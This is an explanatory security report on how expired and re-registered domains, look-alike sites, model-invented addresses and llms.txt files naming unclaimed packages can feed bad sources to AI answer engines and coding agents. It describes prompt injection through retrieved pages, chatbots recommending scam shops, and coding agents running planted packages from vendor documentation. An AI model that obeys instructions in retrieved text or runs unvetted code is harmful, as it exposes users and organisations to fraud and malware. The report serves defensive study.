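# Expired and re-registered domains as a route into the evidence AI systems retrieve

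## How domain names lapse and how answer engines read the web

A domain name is the readable part of a web address, such as "example.com" in a link. A person or organisation leases it for a fixed term rather than owning it outright. If the holder lets the lease run out, the name becomes an expired or lapsed domain, and a stranger can take it over. Once a new party registers it, it is a re-registered domain. The new holder gets the address and any links, encyclopedia footnotes and search listings that still point to it, but not the old pages, which were on the previous holder's server. Residual trust is reliance that a domain earned under one holder and that continues under the next.

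For a long time, re-registered domains mattered mainly to people who clicked on old links. They now also affect answer engines, which search the web, read pages and write an answer with citations, as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini do with web search switched on. People may read only the answer and never open the cited page, so the software has to determine whether that page still comes from the people who made the address worth citing. How the software could get this wrong depends on the rules for ending a domain lease and on how a web page gets into an AI answer.

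### What happens when nobody renews

Each lease involves three parties. The registrant holds the name, the registrar is the company that sells and renews the registration, and the registry runs the master database for every name under one ending. The registry for .com is the American company Verisign, under a contract with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* (2024) allows terms of up to ten years, and a holder can keep renewing for as long as somebody pays. Verisign runs .com as a "thin" registry, meaning it records the dates, the registrar and the nameservers (the machines that tell a browser where to find the site), while the registrar keeps the holder's name and contact details.

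The Larkmoor Asthma Trust, an invented charity, has published advice for parents at a .com address for fifteen years. The charity closes, the treasurer cancels the bank card, and the domain registration expires on 1 March 2026.

The charity should have been warned that its domain was expiring. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires registrars to notify the holder about a month before expiry, again about a week before, and, if nobody has renewed, once more within five days after expiry. Email is enough, but the contact address is often on the domain that is about to stop working, or belongs to a volunteer who left years ago. ICANN recommends, but does not require, that registrars ask for a second address on a different domain.

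On 2 March Verisign's system automatically renews the name for a year and bills the registrar, which gets the money back if it deletes the name within 45 days. ICANN has noted in a working paper that registrants confuse this step with the auto-renewal that registrars sell, where the registrar charges the customer's card. Outsiders can be confused too, because during these weeks the registry's record may show an expiry date a year ahead for a name that no customer has paid to renew.

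The 45 days are a limit on the registrar's refund, although descriptions of the process often present them as a grace period for the holder. ICANN lets registrars delete a name at any time after it expires. The holder does get a noticeable failure, because the registrar must disconnect the name from the old site for at least the last eight days in which the holder can still renew. (If the registrar deletes the name sooner than eight days after expiry, the disconnection lasts from expiry to deletion.) Any page the registrar puts there in the meantime must state that the registration has expired and explain how to renew it. Larkmoor's registrar deletes the name on 10 April, so the advice pages have disappeared by 2 April at the latest.

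| Stage | Length for .com | What the former holder can do | Larkmoor's dates (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-renew grace | Up to 45 days; the registrar may end it sooner | Renew through the registrar | 2 March to 10 April |
| Redemption | 30 days | Ask the registrar to restore the name, usually for an extra fee | 10 April to 10 May |
| Pending deletion | 5 days | Nothing | 10 May to 15 May |
| Release | None | Compete with everybody else | 15 May |

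From the start of redemption, Verisign leaves the name out of the zone file, the list that connects .com names to their nameservers. Its servers must answer any query for the name with an error, so browsers and search engine crawlers cannot reach the site through that name. The stages take about 35 days in total if the registrar deletes the name at once and about 80 if it waits until the refund period ends. Nominet, the British registry, gives the same 45, 30 and 5 days in its *Domain Lifecycle* for the generic endings it handles. Country endings such as .uk follow their own registries' timetables.

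Writing to end the contract would not have helped Larkmoor's treasurer much. Under ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) and Expired Domain Deletion Policy (EDDP)*, the registrar would still have had to delete the name within 45 days, barring exceptional circumstances, and a stranger could then have registered it. Larkmoor could have prevented that only by continuing to pay for the name.

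### Drop catching and expiry auctions

Drop catching means registering a lapsed name at the moment the registry releases it. The timing is easy to predict because a lookup in the name's last days shows the status "pendingDelete". According to ICANN's *EPP Status Codes*, this means the redemption period has run out and the registry will soon purge the name. After that, the first valid request gets the name. Verisign has to process 95% of requests to create a registration within 50 milliseconds, so a person typing into a web form has little chance against a firm whose servers send requests automatically. These firms take orders in advance and usually hold an auction if several customers want the same name.

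Many expired names change hands before they would be released. A registrar's terms of service may allow it to transfer an expired registration to somebody else, and registrars use such terms to auction names during the grace period. ICANN's recovery policy allows for these transfers, though it does not mention auctions. The "registrant at expiration", who held the name just before the transfer, keeps the right to receive renewal notices and to renew the name while the renewal window is open. The timetable above does not cover this route, and ICANN cautions that its chart, the *Life Cycle of a Typical gTLD Domain Name*, may omit some of what registrars do after expiry.

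It is easier to tell that a site has changed hands if its domain name was released and re-registered than if the name was sold at an expiry auction. A released name returns errors for at least 35 days and comes back with a new creation date. A name sold at auction shows neither sign because the registry never deletes the old registration, so a fifteen-year-old domain keeps its original creation date under the new holder.

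The former holder has weak recourse in either case. Once the redemption period is over, a trademark or other legal right in the name gives a claim to it, but years of use alone do not. Such claims usually go through the UDRP, ICANN's procedure for disputes between trademark owners and domain holders. In slides for registrars, ICANN (2015) listed a pending UDRP action and a court order among the few reasons not to cancel an unrenewed name. Larkmoor never registered a trademark and has no trustees left to bring a complaint. Many other organisations whose names lapse for good will also have no one left to bring one.

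### From a web page to a cited answer

Long before anyone asks a question, a search engine sends out a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads the pages it finds. The engine keeps a copy and a description of each page in its search index. When a query arrives, it uses this stored information to rank the pages by how well they seem to match and by their standing, which it infers partly from links on other sites. Larkmoor's page on cleaning an inhaler spacer went into the index in February, along with the links to it from clinics and school websites, and the domain's expiry does not remove the page from the index.

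How long such a record stays out of date varies by page. In *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, a help page for organisations that restrict ChatGPT to stored web content, OpenAI promises no refresh schedule for any particular address. It lists new, rarely visited and "low-signal" pages among those likely to be missing or stale. The advice pages of a small closed charity fit that description fairly well.

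According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model searching the web can issue a search, open a page, and look for particular text within the page. When the model first chooses which results to open, it has seen only what the index holds about each site. It can revise its queries as it reads.

The system then fetches the chosen page. This is the only step at which it may get the current version of the site, depending on the product and its settings. OpenAI's developer tool uses live access by default, but a developer can switch it off so that the model receives only stored pages. According to a developer's blog post, *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's command-line coding assistant in its standard modes takes results from an index that OpenAI maintains, unless the user asks for live pages.

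Google's arrangement is less clear. Gemini can use Google Search to find pages and a second tool to analyse their full text (Fortin, 2025, *URL context tool for Gemini API now generally available*). According to Google's guide, *URL context*, the second tool tries an internal cache first and loads the live page only if the cache has no copy. But the guide also lists as a limitation that the tool does not fetch live versions of web pages. The most likely explanation is that Google loads the live site for pages it has never stored and otherwise uses its stored copy, however old.

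Finally, the model writes its summary and attaches citations. In OpenAI's tool, a citation gives the page's address, its title and the place in the answer that it supports, but doesn't identify the domain's current holder. The model often consults more pages than it cites, so a page may influence an answer without being cited. Developers can request the full list of pages consulted.

A company that sells herbal remedies gets Larkmoor's domain name, which it had ordered from a drop-catching firm. Verisign has to get 95% of changes onto its nameservers within three minutes, so the company can have a site running on 15 May. It puts a page about its products at the same URL where the charity used to explain how to clean a spacer. In July a parent asks an answer engine how to clean a spacer.

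Suppose the engine's index still dates from February. If the engine fetches pages live, its search finds the charity's page, ranked on the charity's links, but the model opens the address and reads the company's text, which it may cite under a domain that clinics recommend. If the engine reads from storage, the parent gets the charity's old advice, which may still be sound, with a link that leads to an advertisement. A crawler that visited again in June would have stored the company's page, so the cached and live text would both be the company's. If a crawler visited in April, while the address was returning errors, the search engine may have dropped the page, and the company would have to get the address indexed again. The outcome depends on when the crawler last visited and whether the engine reads live.

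OpenAI also lets developers restrict a search to as many as 100 approved domains. This keeps out unknown sites, but the list identifies sites only by domain name, so a domain stays approved after its owner changes. If a health app's developer approved Larkmoor's domain in 2025, the remedy company's page passes the filter in 2026.

The company might also write text aimed at the AI system instead of the parent. Prompt injection is text in retrieved material that an AI system follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Vaughan treats every search result as untrusted for this reason, and recommends cached search as a mitigation because a live fetch can return a page with hidden instructions. Cached search gives less current results, and its protection is partial because, as OpenAI warns, stored pages can also contain malicious instructions. In Larkmoor's case, the cache helps only if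 the crawler made its copy before 15 May.

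## Trust that outlives a domain's owner

In 2025 a developer sensibly put the domain of Larkmoor, a charity, on a health app's approved list. A year later the domain belongs to a company that sells herbal remedies, and the app still treats it as approved. Lever, Walls and colleagues introduced the term residual trust in *Domain-Z* (2016) for the historical reputation that passes to a domain's new owner in this way. That reputation consists of decisions that other parties made and still act on, although the term makes it sound like a feature of the domain. A definition that can settle awkward cases therefore has to start from the party relying on the domain.

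*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) defines an ownership epoch as a period in which a single user continuously controls a domain name. Trust in a domain is residual if a party judges the domain at time t0 and acts on that judgement at a later time t1, but the ownership epoch in which it made the judgement ended in between. For the health app, t0 is the day in 2025 when the developer approved the domain, and t1 is when the parent asked the question in July 2026. The epoch ended on 10 May 2026, when Larkmoor lost its last chance to restore the name.

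### Testing the definition

Larkmoor might instead have kept its domain and hired a director who filled the site with advertisements for remedies. Parents would be just as badly served, but their trust would not be residual, because the organisation that earned it would be the one betraying it. No registration record would show the change, so somebody would have to read the pages to notice it. The definition therefore requires the epoch to end, because otherwise it would cover every site that gets worse.

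A harder case is a publisher that sells a medical magazine, including its domain, to a buyer who keeps all the editors. Control has changed, so a reader's old trust is residual, but it is probably still deserved. The definition covers out-of-date judgements, and some of those will still be correct. We could add a condition that the editors must have left, but outsiders can rarely see who the editors are, and the buyer could dismiss them next month. The definition is also less clear if the buyer acquires the whole company, because the company remains the registrant while different people control it.

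An owner may forget to renew a domain, lose it and register it again the day after its release. Lever mentions this as a real possibility in Dark Reading's *Domain Abuse Sinks ‘Anchors Of Trust’*. Control was interrupted, so strictly one epoch ended and another began, but the holder is the same and the old judgement is as good as it was. The definition should therefore also require the holder at t1 to be a different party. Researchers can seldom check this, because registration records now hide most holders' names. The problem doesn't arise if an owner recovers a name before its release. The makers of the photo editor Gimp, for example, failed to renew their domain, but users noticed the outage within days and the project got the name back during the grace period.

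Suppose a speculator registers Larkmoor's name and parks it, showing only advertisements until a buyer comes along. A parent who follows a clinic's link sees the advertisements and closes the tab. She relied on the clinic's judgement to get there, but it did not lead her to believe anything on the page. The health app still accepts the domain, and a search engine that still ranks it for questions about inhalers is also relying on the charity's record. The same domain can carry residual trust for one party and none for another at the same time, which is why the definition requires somebody to act on the old judgement.

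Finally, a walking club in a village called Larkmoor might register the name in good faith. A neighbour who hears of the club and types in the address has no earlier judgement to rely on, so no residual trust is involved. But if the club's page on walking with asthma ranks well because clinics once linked to the charity, the ranking depends on the charity's reputation. The club's intent matters for deciding whether it has abused that trust, but the trust is residual either way.

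A domain's bad reputation also carries over to its next owner. Lever and colleagues call this negative residual trust and give the example of the 2013 film *Unstoppable*, whose makers bought a domain that an earlier holder had used for spam. Facebook's automatic filter blocked the domain, and the producer and fans accused Facebook of censorship.

### Check once, check for a term, or check every time

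Browsers do not warn users when a domain has changed owners. The encryption protocol TLS confirms that a connection leads to the named domain, and a new owner can get a certificate for it as easily as the old one did. Camera and microphone permissions also carry over to the next owner because users grant them to the domain name, as Dark Reading's *Are You Prepared for a Zombie (Domain) Apocalypse?* explains.

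*Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) explains that browsers could once store a site's cryptographic key and detect when it changed. This feature might have helped reveal a change of owner, but it is now deprecated, partly because a mistake could make a site unusable, and a changed key might have meant only a badly configured server. The party relying on a domain therefore has to decide for itself when to check it again.

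The simplest design is to check a source once and trust it from then on. An unofficial repository of multimedia software for Debian, a version of Linux, became popular enough that many users added its address to the list from which their computers fetch updates. The operator later moved to a different domain and the old one expired. According to Lever and colleagues, a party unknown to the Debian community then registered it, and Debian's maintainers had to ask users to remove the address by hand because their computers were still set to use it.

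A second design gives each judgement an expiry date. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a domain and then issues a TLS certificate that lasts, say, 90 days. If the applicant loses the domain on day 15, the certificate stays valid for another 75 days, and after that the former holder cannot renew it.

The most cautious design is to check at every use and keep the result for no more than a few minutes.

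All three fit one formula. If a judgement made at t0 lasts for a period V, and the epoch ends at time e, the judgement is stale for at most t0 + V − e. Checking once makes V unlimited, and checking every time cuts it to minutes. The formula assumes that any check made after the domain changes hands will fail, which isn't always true.

### Stale links in certificates, wallets and software

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues compared these designs in systems that use domain names as identifiers. They call a link between a domain and something else a "zombie" if the system still accepts it after the epoch in which it was created.

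One of the systems is the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which lets people send cryptocurrency to a readable name instead of a long wallet address. A domain's owner can import it into ENS in two ways. The older, on-chain method writes a permanent entry to the Ethereum blockchain after a single proof of control. With the "gasless" method, available since 2024, the owner puts the wallet's details in a signed record in the domain's DNS settings, and ENS checks that record each time the name is used. The researchers also studied Maven Central, a public store from which programmers' tools download Java software. Whoever proves control of example.com there can publish packages under the namespace "com.example". The third system was TLS certificates. The researchers sampled 52.2 million certificates on 23.6 million newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026.

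Registries do not publish ownership histories, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. They combined daily lists of the names that registries had connected to nameservers, their own daily DNS queries, and RDAP, the public lookup service for registration records. A new creation date in RDAP marked the start of a new epoch. Where RDAP was inconclusive, they took an absence of 80 days or more as evidence that the name had lapsed, and treated shorter gaps as interruptions within one epoch. They then checked, for each link, whether the epoch in which it was created had ended.

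| System | When it checks the domain | Stale links | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS, on-chain | Once | 23.8% of 1,882 imports | No limit; median age so far 1.9 years |
| Maven Central | Once | 15.2% of 31,853 namespaces | No limit; median age so far 3.5 years |
| TLS certificates for new domains | At issue, with an expiry date | About 2.7% of active certificates | Until expiry; median 75 days |
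| ENS, gasless | At every use | None, by design | Minutes at most |

The method probably misses more ownership changes than it falsely identifies. The 80-day rule misses many drop-caught names because they are gone for a much shorter time, unless RDAP has supplied the new creation date. The method cannot detect ordinary sales or expiry auctions. It also mistakes an owner who buys back a lapsed name for a new one. The researchers are still trying to obtain actual registration histories from a major registry to check their reconstruction.

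The figure for on-chain ENS is a little uncertain. The draft gives 425 stale links, which is 22.6% of 1,882, not 23.8%, and elsewhere it counts 423 or 456. A range of 22% to 24% is safer. The zero for gasless ENS is deduced from the design, because a holder who loses the domain also loses the record.

The table's figures are hard to compare across designs because they cover different periods. Maven Central has had about twenty years to accumulate stale links and on-chain ENS about seven, while the certificate sample covers about six months of new names. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues warn that new domains are unusually short-lived, so 2.7% probably overstates the share among all certificates. About two-fifths of the stale certificates belonged to names that disappeared within five days of registration, which suggests throwaway use or removal for abuse, whereas most stale links in the two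 check-once systems arose because somebody didn't renew a name.

The comparison within ENS is the most convincing because the gasless and on-chain methods serve the same purpose. Since late 2025, more than 10,000 gasless links have stopped working after the records they depended on disappeared. All of them would have stayed in force if their owners had used the on-chain method.

Evidence from certificates suggests that check-once systems may not be able to rely on cancelling stale links when somebody notices them. Authorities can revoke a certificate early, but they had revoked only 4.3% of the stale ones. About a third of the stale certificates were still in use on a server 60 days or more after the domain's registration ended. Shorter terms look more promising. Certificate authorities and browser makers have agreed to cut the maximum term to 47 days by 2029, which the researchers expect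 to halve the typical stale period.

People have published software under Maven Central namespaces after the linked domains expired. Of the 4,053 namespaces whose domain lapse the researchers could date, 547 received new software versions afterwards. In 214 of those, publication continued after somebody had registered the domain again. Sonatype, the company that runs the store, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts tied to expired domains, but the researchers found such publishing as late as 2026. They can't tell whether these publishers are attackers. Some may be the original developers, who can still use their old accounts or may have bought the domain back.

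Most of these stale links benefit the former holder, but in Larkmoor's case the new holder benefits from trust in the old one. Even checking the link every time would not catch this. If the charity had taken donations through gasless ENS, the remedy company could publish its own wallet address in the domain's settings. The check would pass, because it confirms only that the current holder endorses the wallet, and a donor who remembered the charity's domain would pay the company. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues call this attack "linked name takeover". They saw no sign of it in on-chain ENS, where no new domain owner has ever replaced a stale link. To protect the donor, a check would have to compare the current holder with the one the donor originally trusted.

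### Links, footnotes and scores

The study did not cover ordinary web links, so placing them in its scheme is an inference.

A backlink, a link from one site to another, belongs with the check-once systems. Suppose a clinic's web editor reads Larkmoor's page in 2014 and links to it. The link doesn't expire, and nothing prompts the editor to check the page again. This check is even weaker than Maven Central's, because the editor read the page but never verified who controlled the domain. Lists of approved domains work the same way, as do encyclopedia footnotes, although a later editor may happen to test one.

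A reputation score can still be a check-once design even if a search engine recalculates it every day, because the calculation may rely on old links. If Larkmoor's score comes from links that clinics made between 2012 and 2020, today's score reflects judgements about a charity that has closed. Daily recalculation works like a short expiry date only if it discounts links from before the current epoch.

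Lists of good and bad domains have the same problem. Lever and colleagues found that benign domains often stay on whitelists after they change owner, because the change is hard to discover. Blacklists were slow too. Of 238,279 domains that malicious software contacted after the domains expired, only 1.4% ever appeared on one of the eight public blacklists in the study. Contact by such software doesn't prove that a domain is harmful, so the share of harmful domains that the blacklists missed is unknown.

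An answer engine does not solve the problem by loading pages live. Each live fetch checks the text now at the address, but the engine chose that address because of older links. The fetch does not test whether those links were about the domain's current owner.

Checking links each time somebody uses them is technically possible. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) describes a system that lets a website's administrators protect visitors by writing rules for each external resource. Before a visitor's browser requests a resource, a small program on the site asks a server whether the resource still meets its rules, and blocks the request if it fails any of them. The server reuses recent verdicts, so strictly speaking each verdict has a very short expiry date, and the resource isn't rechecked on every use. In a test on copies of 450 sites, the system added hundreds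 of milliseconds to the first page load and almost nothing to reloads.

The older web standard for this purpose compares a script with a stored fingerprint and rejects the script if it has changed. This suits few resources, because only 3% of scripts in an earlier crawl had unchanging content, and it does not apply to ordinary links that people click. The new system covers those links, but it protects visitors to the site that installs it and leaves the links in the page. A search engine that counts the clinic's links would presumably still count the one to Larkmoor.

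### How often lapsed names return, and for what

How much this matters depends on how often people re-register lapsed domains. Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2016) wrote that researchers did not understand well how often or how quickly this happens, and that many had oversimplified the expiry process.

The volume of re-registrations is now fairly well established. For *Echoes of the Past* (2026), Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues examined 144.6 million registration records over 32 days in July and August 2025. They identified re-registrations by looking for names with an earlier creation date on file, and counted 1.5 million, or about 46,600 a day. More than 210,000 of the names had expired and been re-registered at least twice. The security company Infoblox, which supplied data and staff for that study, has since counted a similar rate of about 50,400 a day in the first half of 2026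 for generic endings such as .com alone, according to the news article *Inherited Trust as an Attack Tool*. The 2025 count also included country endings, so the difference between the two figures doesn't give a growth rate.

Most of these names had little reputation to pass on. More than half of those in the 2025 study dated from 2023 or later, and Infoblox's customers, which are companies and other large organisations, queried only 66,000 of the 1.5 million. Query counts may miss what matters to a search engine, because a name can have valuable links even if nobody at those organisations looked it up.

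Muzammil and colleagues judged 9,171 of the 66,000 names, or 13.9%, to be malicious. The count combines names that Infoblox already had on file with 3,841 that a new classifier picked out, of which it labelled 3,039 as gambling sites, 312 as adult sites and 308 as scams. "Malicious" is therefore a broad label. One of the researchers' examples is a gambling page on a golf club's old domain, which may be a danger to visitors but doesn't pretend to be the golf club. The other 86.1%, labelled "benign", include parked pages, error messages and half-built sites, so that label doesn't mean the old site is back.

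Lever and colleagues are still the main source on the longer trend. They compared 179 million expired domains with eight public blacklists and with records of the domains that malicious software contacted. For 2009 to 2015, they found 27,758 domains that were blacklisted only after they expired, or 8.7% of all blacklisted domains. Such cases rose from 784 in 2009–2012 to more than 9,000 in 2014 alone, although the number also depends on how many names the lists added each year.

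The paper treats these as cases of people exploiting residual trust, and some surely were. More than 100 of the domains ranked among the 10,000 most popular websites on the day they were blacklisted. But on average 692 days passed between expiry and blacklisting. Someone who wanted to exploit a domain's reputation would not normally wait almost two years, so some of the buyers may just have wanted a cheap, available name. The delay could also mean that the blacklists were slow to notice. The data can't separate these explanations.

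A 2022 study by So and colleagues tested this trust more directly by taking over lapsed domains and recording who still contacted them. In 2019 they registered 201 expired domains for $1,464.64, about $7 each, and set up servers that logged every request. They also ran 52 identical servers with no domain attached, to recognise the automated scanners that probe every machine on the internet. In four months the domains received 650.7 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses.

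Those totals come mostly from a few domains. On more than 95% of the domains, over 95% of the visiting addresses behaved like bots. The domain of a former file-sharing service alone drew 2.5 million addresses. Another, once used by a service that tracked the use of university computer labs, received 144 million requests from software that nobody had updated. The researchers measured what an attacker could have done with this traffic but did not attack anybody.

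Requests from the lab software held steady for the whole period, whereas visits to a former sports news site died away in less than a month. Human readers apparently noticed that the site had gone, while the software kept following its old instructions. An answer engine that picks sources from old links is likely to behave more like the lab software, though the experiment did not include one.

The sample may also understate the value of a well-linked name, because So and colleagues deliberately chose names that drop-catching firms had left unclaimed. Those firms look for names with past popularity and existing search listings.

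## Lapsed domains compared with hacked sites, look-alikes and invented addresses

The parent who asked about inhaler spacers got a link to the remedy company because Larkmoor's domain had changed hands, but something similar could have happened without any domain lapsing. An intruder could have broken into the charity's site while the charity was still running, or a fraudster could have registered a name similar to the charity's. The model could also have made up the address, or copied an address on an unowned domain from another site's documentation.

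Studies and news reports sometimes count lapsed domains, hacked sites, look-alikes and invented addresses together. The cases differ in who controls the address and why people trust it, so a check that catches one may miss another.

| Case | Who controls the address | Where its credibility comes from | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domain, re-registered | A new holder | Links and rankings that the former holder earned | A new creation date or a gap in the registration; pages that don't match the old ones |
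| Hacked site | The same owner, with an intruder adding pages | The owner's own reputation | Pages that don't fit the rest of the site |
| Look-alike domain | A stranger | The brand that the name resembles | The brand's own list of its sites; a recent creation date |
| Invented address | Nobody, until someone registers it | The model that wrote it | A registration lookup |
| Unclaimed name in documentation | Nobody, until someone registers it | The site that published the documentation | A lookup for every name in the file, repeated over time |

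### Hacked sites

Hacking Larkmoor's site would not change who owns the domain, so the clinics' trust in it would not be residual, even though the intruder would benefit from that trust much as the remedy company does.

The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks online attacks, reported that a search for a calculator turned up a listing on a driving school's website. The link redirected to an online marketplace whose domain had been registered about 12 days earlier. The school's sitemap, the list of pages a site publishes for crawlers, contained a large number of such listings. A shop that new would presumably struggle to rank in search results on its own, so it relied on the driving school's ranking.

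A searcher could not tell from the listing whether an intruder had broken into the school's site or the school had closed and lost its domain. The Internet Storm Center treats the case as a break-in. A domain creation date later than the school's last known activity would point to a re-registration, but an earlier date would not rule one out, because a domain sold at an expiry auction can keep its original creation date. The rest of the site is a better guide, since an intruder has no reason to remove the school's timetable and prices, and a new holder doesn't have the old pages unless he copies them from an archive.

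The remedy also differs. Somebody can phone the driving school, which can delete the listings and keep its domain, but nobody is left at Larkmoor to contact.

### Look-alike domains

A look-alike domain is a name someone registers because it resembles a brand's. It inherits no links, and any credibility it has comes from a reader or model mistaking it for the brand's own domain.

The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and another retailer, Next, absorbed it, so it no longer had its own website. In June, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to cloned versions of Russell & Bromley and of the furnishings chain Dunelm. The clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Their names combined the brand's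 name with words such as "official" or "London".

As in the Larkmoor case, the fraudsters exploited demand for a defunct business, but they used newly coined names, so the clones inherited no links or search ranking from an earlier holder. The usual check for a look-alike, comparing it with the brand's official site, also no longer worked, so a shopper had to know that Next had taken over the brand.

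Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that somebody had "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT by getting misleading content into the data it relies on. According to Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026), OpenAI said it had removed two Russell & Bromley clones from its search index. This points to a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT found the sites by searching, since removing them from the index would be of little use if it had learned their addresses in training.

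In a larger test in September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper.

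Podqi's "risky" category covers several of the cases in the table. As Infobae explains, it includes sites that imitate a shop or sell copies, old brand domains that somebody else had re-registered, and dead sites. Podqi examined 4,437 domains and classed 718 as risky, and unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) divides these into 351 suspected fakes and 367 dead domains. Just over half of the risky domains were therefore not operating as shops, and neither outlet counts re-registered ones separately. The 15%, 8% and 4% therefore don't measure how often chatbots recommend look-alikes, and they are even less informative about lapsed domains.

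Podqi counts dead sites because anyone could buy the name and open a counterfeit shop there, but this is true only of names that nobody holds. According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*, Podqi's dead-site category includes sites that show a blank page, and those domains still have holders. In one answer, ChatGPT warned that copies of Birkenstock's sandals were common on cut-price marketplaces, then cited a dead domain as a source. If that domain lapses and somebody re-registers it, they will hold a name that a chatbot has already cited.

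Look-alikes seem to appear most often when the question makes them plausible answers. When asked about a brand's regional websites, the chatbots showed a risky site in 16% of answers, including for some of the roughly forty brands that have no regional shops. Of the risky sites in these answers, 36% had a country ending or the name of a region in their address. When asked where to buy a brand, the chatbots showed a risky site in 6% of answers, but only one of those 82 answers contained a warning.

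These rates probably exceed what ordinary shoppers would see. Podqi wrote the questions itself, and its brands included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. It also used different AI models to classify sites in its two rounds of testing. Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, and one of the tested brands is a client.

Its advice is to start from the brand's main website and look for the regional shop there. This is a good way to avoid look-alikes, but if the brand's main domain has lapsed and someone else has registered it, the advice sends the shopper to the new holder.

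### Addresses that a model makes up

A language model that answers without searching generates web addresses the way it generates other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. It can therefore produce a plausible address that nobody has ever registered.

In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using simple requests like those a user might make after losing a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the models gave 131 hostnames, 34% of them outside the brands' control. A hostname is a full name such as login.example.com, and several can share one domain. The 34% matches the 97 domains behind those hostnames, not the hostnames themselves. The right brand owned 64 of the domains, unrelated businesses owned 5, and the other 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive.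 Netcraft warns that those 28 are open to takeover, but a parked domain already has an owner, and the company doesn't say how many were unregistered.

Those models were not browsing the web. In June 2026, Netcraft asked similar questions of four products that do browse: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*). They gave 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. About 49 answers, or 1.7%, included a malicious link to a live site that attackers controlled.

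The 34% and 1.7% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts every domain that the brand didn't control, harmful or not, and the second counts only answers with malicious links. The 2026 test also concentrated on some of the world's largest banks and retailers, whereas in 2025 the models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global companies. Netcraft concludes that the risk has moved from invented names to real attacker sites. That may be right, but much of the difference probably comes from testing products that search in 2026 and models that don't in 2025.

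Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026) covers invented names on a much larger scale. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, put 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models released in 2025 and collected 2.1 million different addresses. About 37% did not resolve, and from these the team extracted roughly 250,000 unregistered domains, which it calls "phantom" domains. The team wrote the prompts to provoke invention, for instance by exploiting a model's tendency to accept a false premise, so an ordinary user would presumably get dead addresses less often.

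The figure of 250,000 phantom domains is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Only 10.8% of the dead addresses, about 87,630, had an unregistered main domain. Unit 42 describes the others as invented pages or subdomains on existing domains. That would allow at most 87,630 phantom domains, unless the categories refer to the form of the address and not to whether the domain is registered.

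Unlike a lapsed domain, a phantom domain has no history when somebody registers it, so it passes filters that look for a bad record. Larkmoor's domain passes the same filters because its record is good. A rule that flags newly created domains would catch the phantom domain. It would also catch Larkmoor's, unless the remedy company had bought it at an expiry auction.

Unit 42 presents several cases in which attackers registered names that its models also generated. On 8 March 2026 both models generated addresses on a domain resembling that of a postal service's online marketplace, and on 31 March somebody registered the domain and put up a phishing site. The attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant, and Unit 42 argues that the attacker and the models arrived at the name in the same way. The evidence shows that an assistant helped write the site, but not that it suggested the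 address. Fraudsters were combining brand names with obvious words long before chatbots existed, and a model that has learned how companies name things will produce the same combinations. In another case, involving a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the attacker registered the name 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it.

Two of the domain names in these cases, including the Emirati one, had been registered before. The second of the two resembles the name of a European retail bank, and Unit 42 doesn't identify its previous holder. If the bank once held the domain, the model may have reproduced a real address that had since lapsed. The case would then belong with Larkmoor's, although the answer would look the same to a user as an invented address.

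### Documentation that names things nobody owns

AI agents that write software often follow instructions on vendors' websites. Some sites publish a file for this purpose, llms.txt, which Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, describes as a small map of the site for language models. The file may also tell agents which software packages to install.

In August 2026 researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, reported that they had scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms, and found 8,265 of these files. On 120 sites, about 2% of those scanned, a file named at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. These figures come from a news report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI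 agents into running arbitrary code* gives slightly different totals, with 8,565 files and 237 unclaimed references.

The researchers then registered a few of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company did so within an hour, followed by a few dozen more at other companies. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included the coding agents Claude, Codex and Hermes. In a separate trial, a one-line request to build a project from a vendor's documentation, with no mention of llms.txt, was enough to get the planted package run. According to Tom's Hardware, two OpenAI models ran it at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 on medium effort ran it 30% of the time.

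Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) describes a command in a file published by Clerk, a company that provides user login services. The command named a package that did not exist in npm, the main public store of JavaScript software, and a stranger registered the name and put malware there. Clerk corrected the file after researchers warned the company, and said that agents that ran the program of the same name from Clerk's own plugin had been safe. The package name had no earlier use that could have earned it trust, and an agent would have relied on it only because Clerk's site gave the command.

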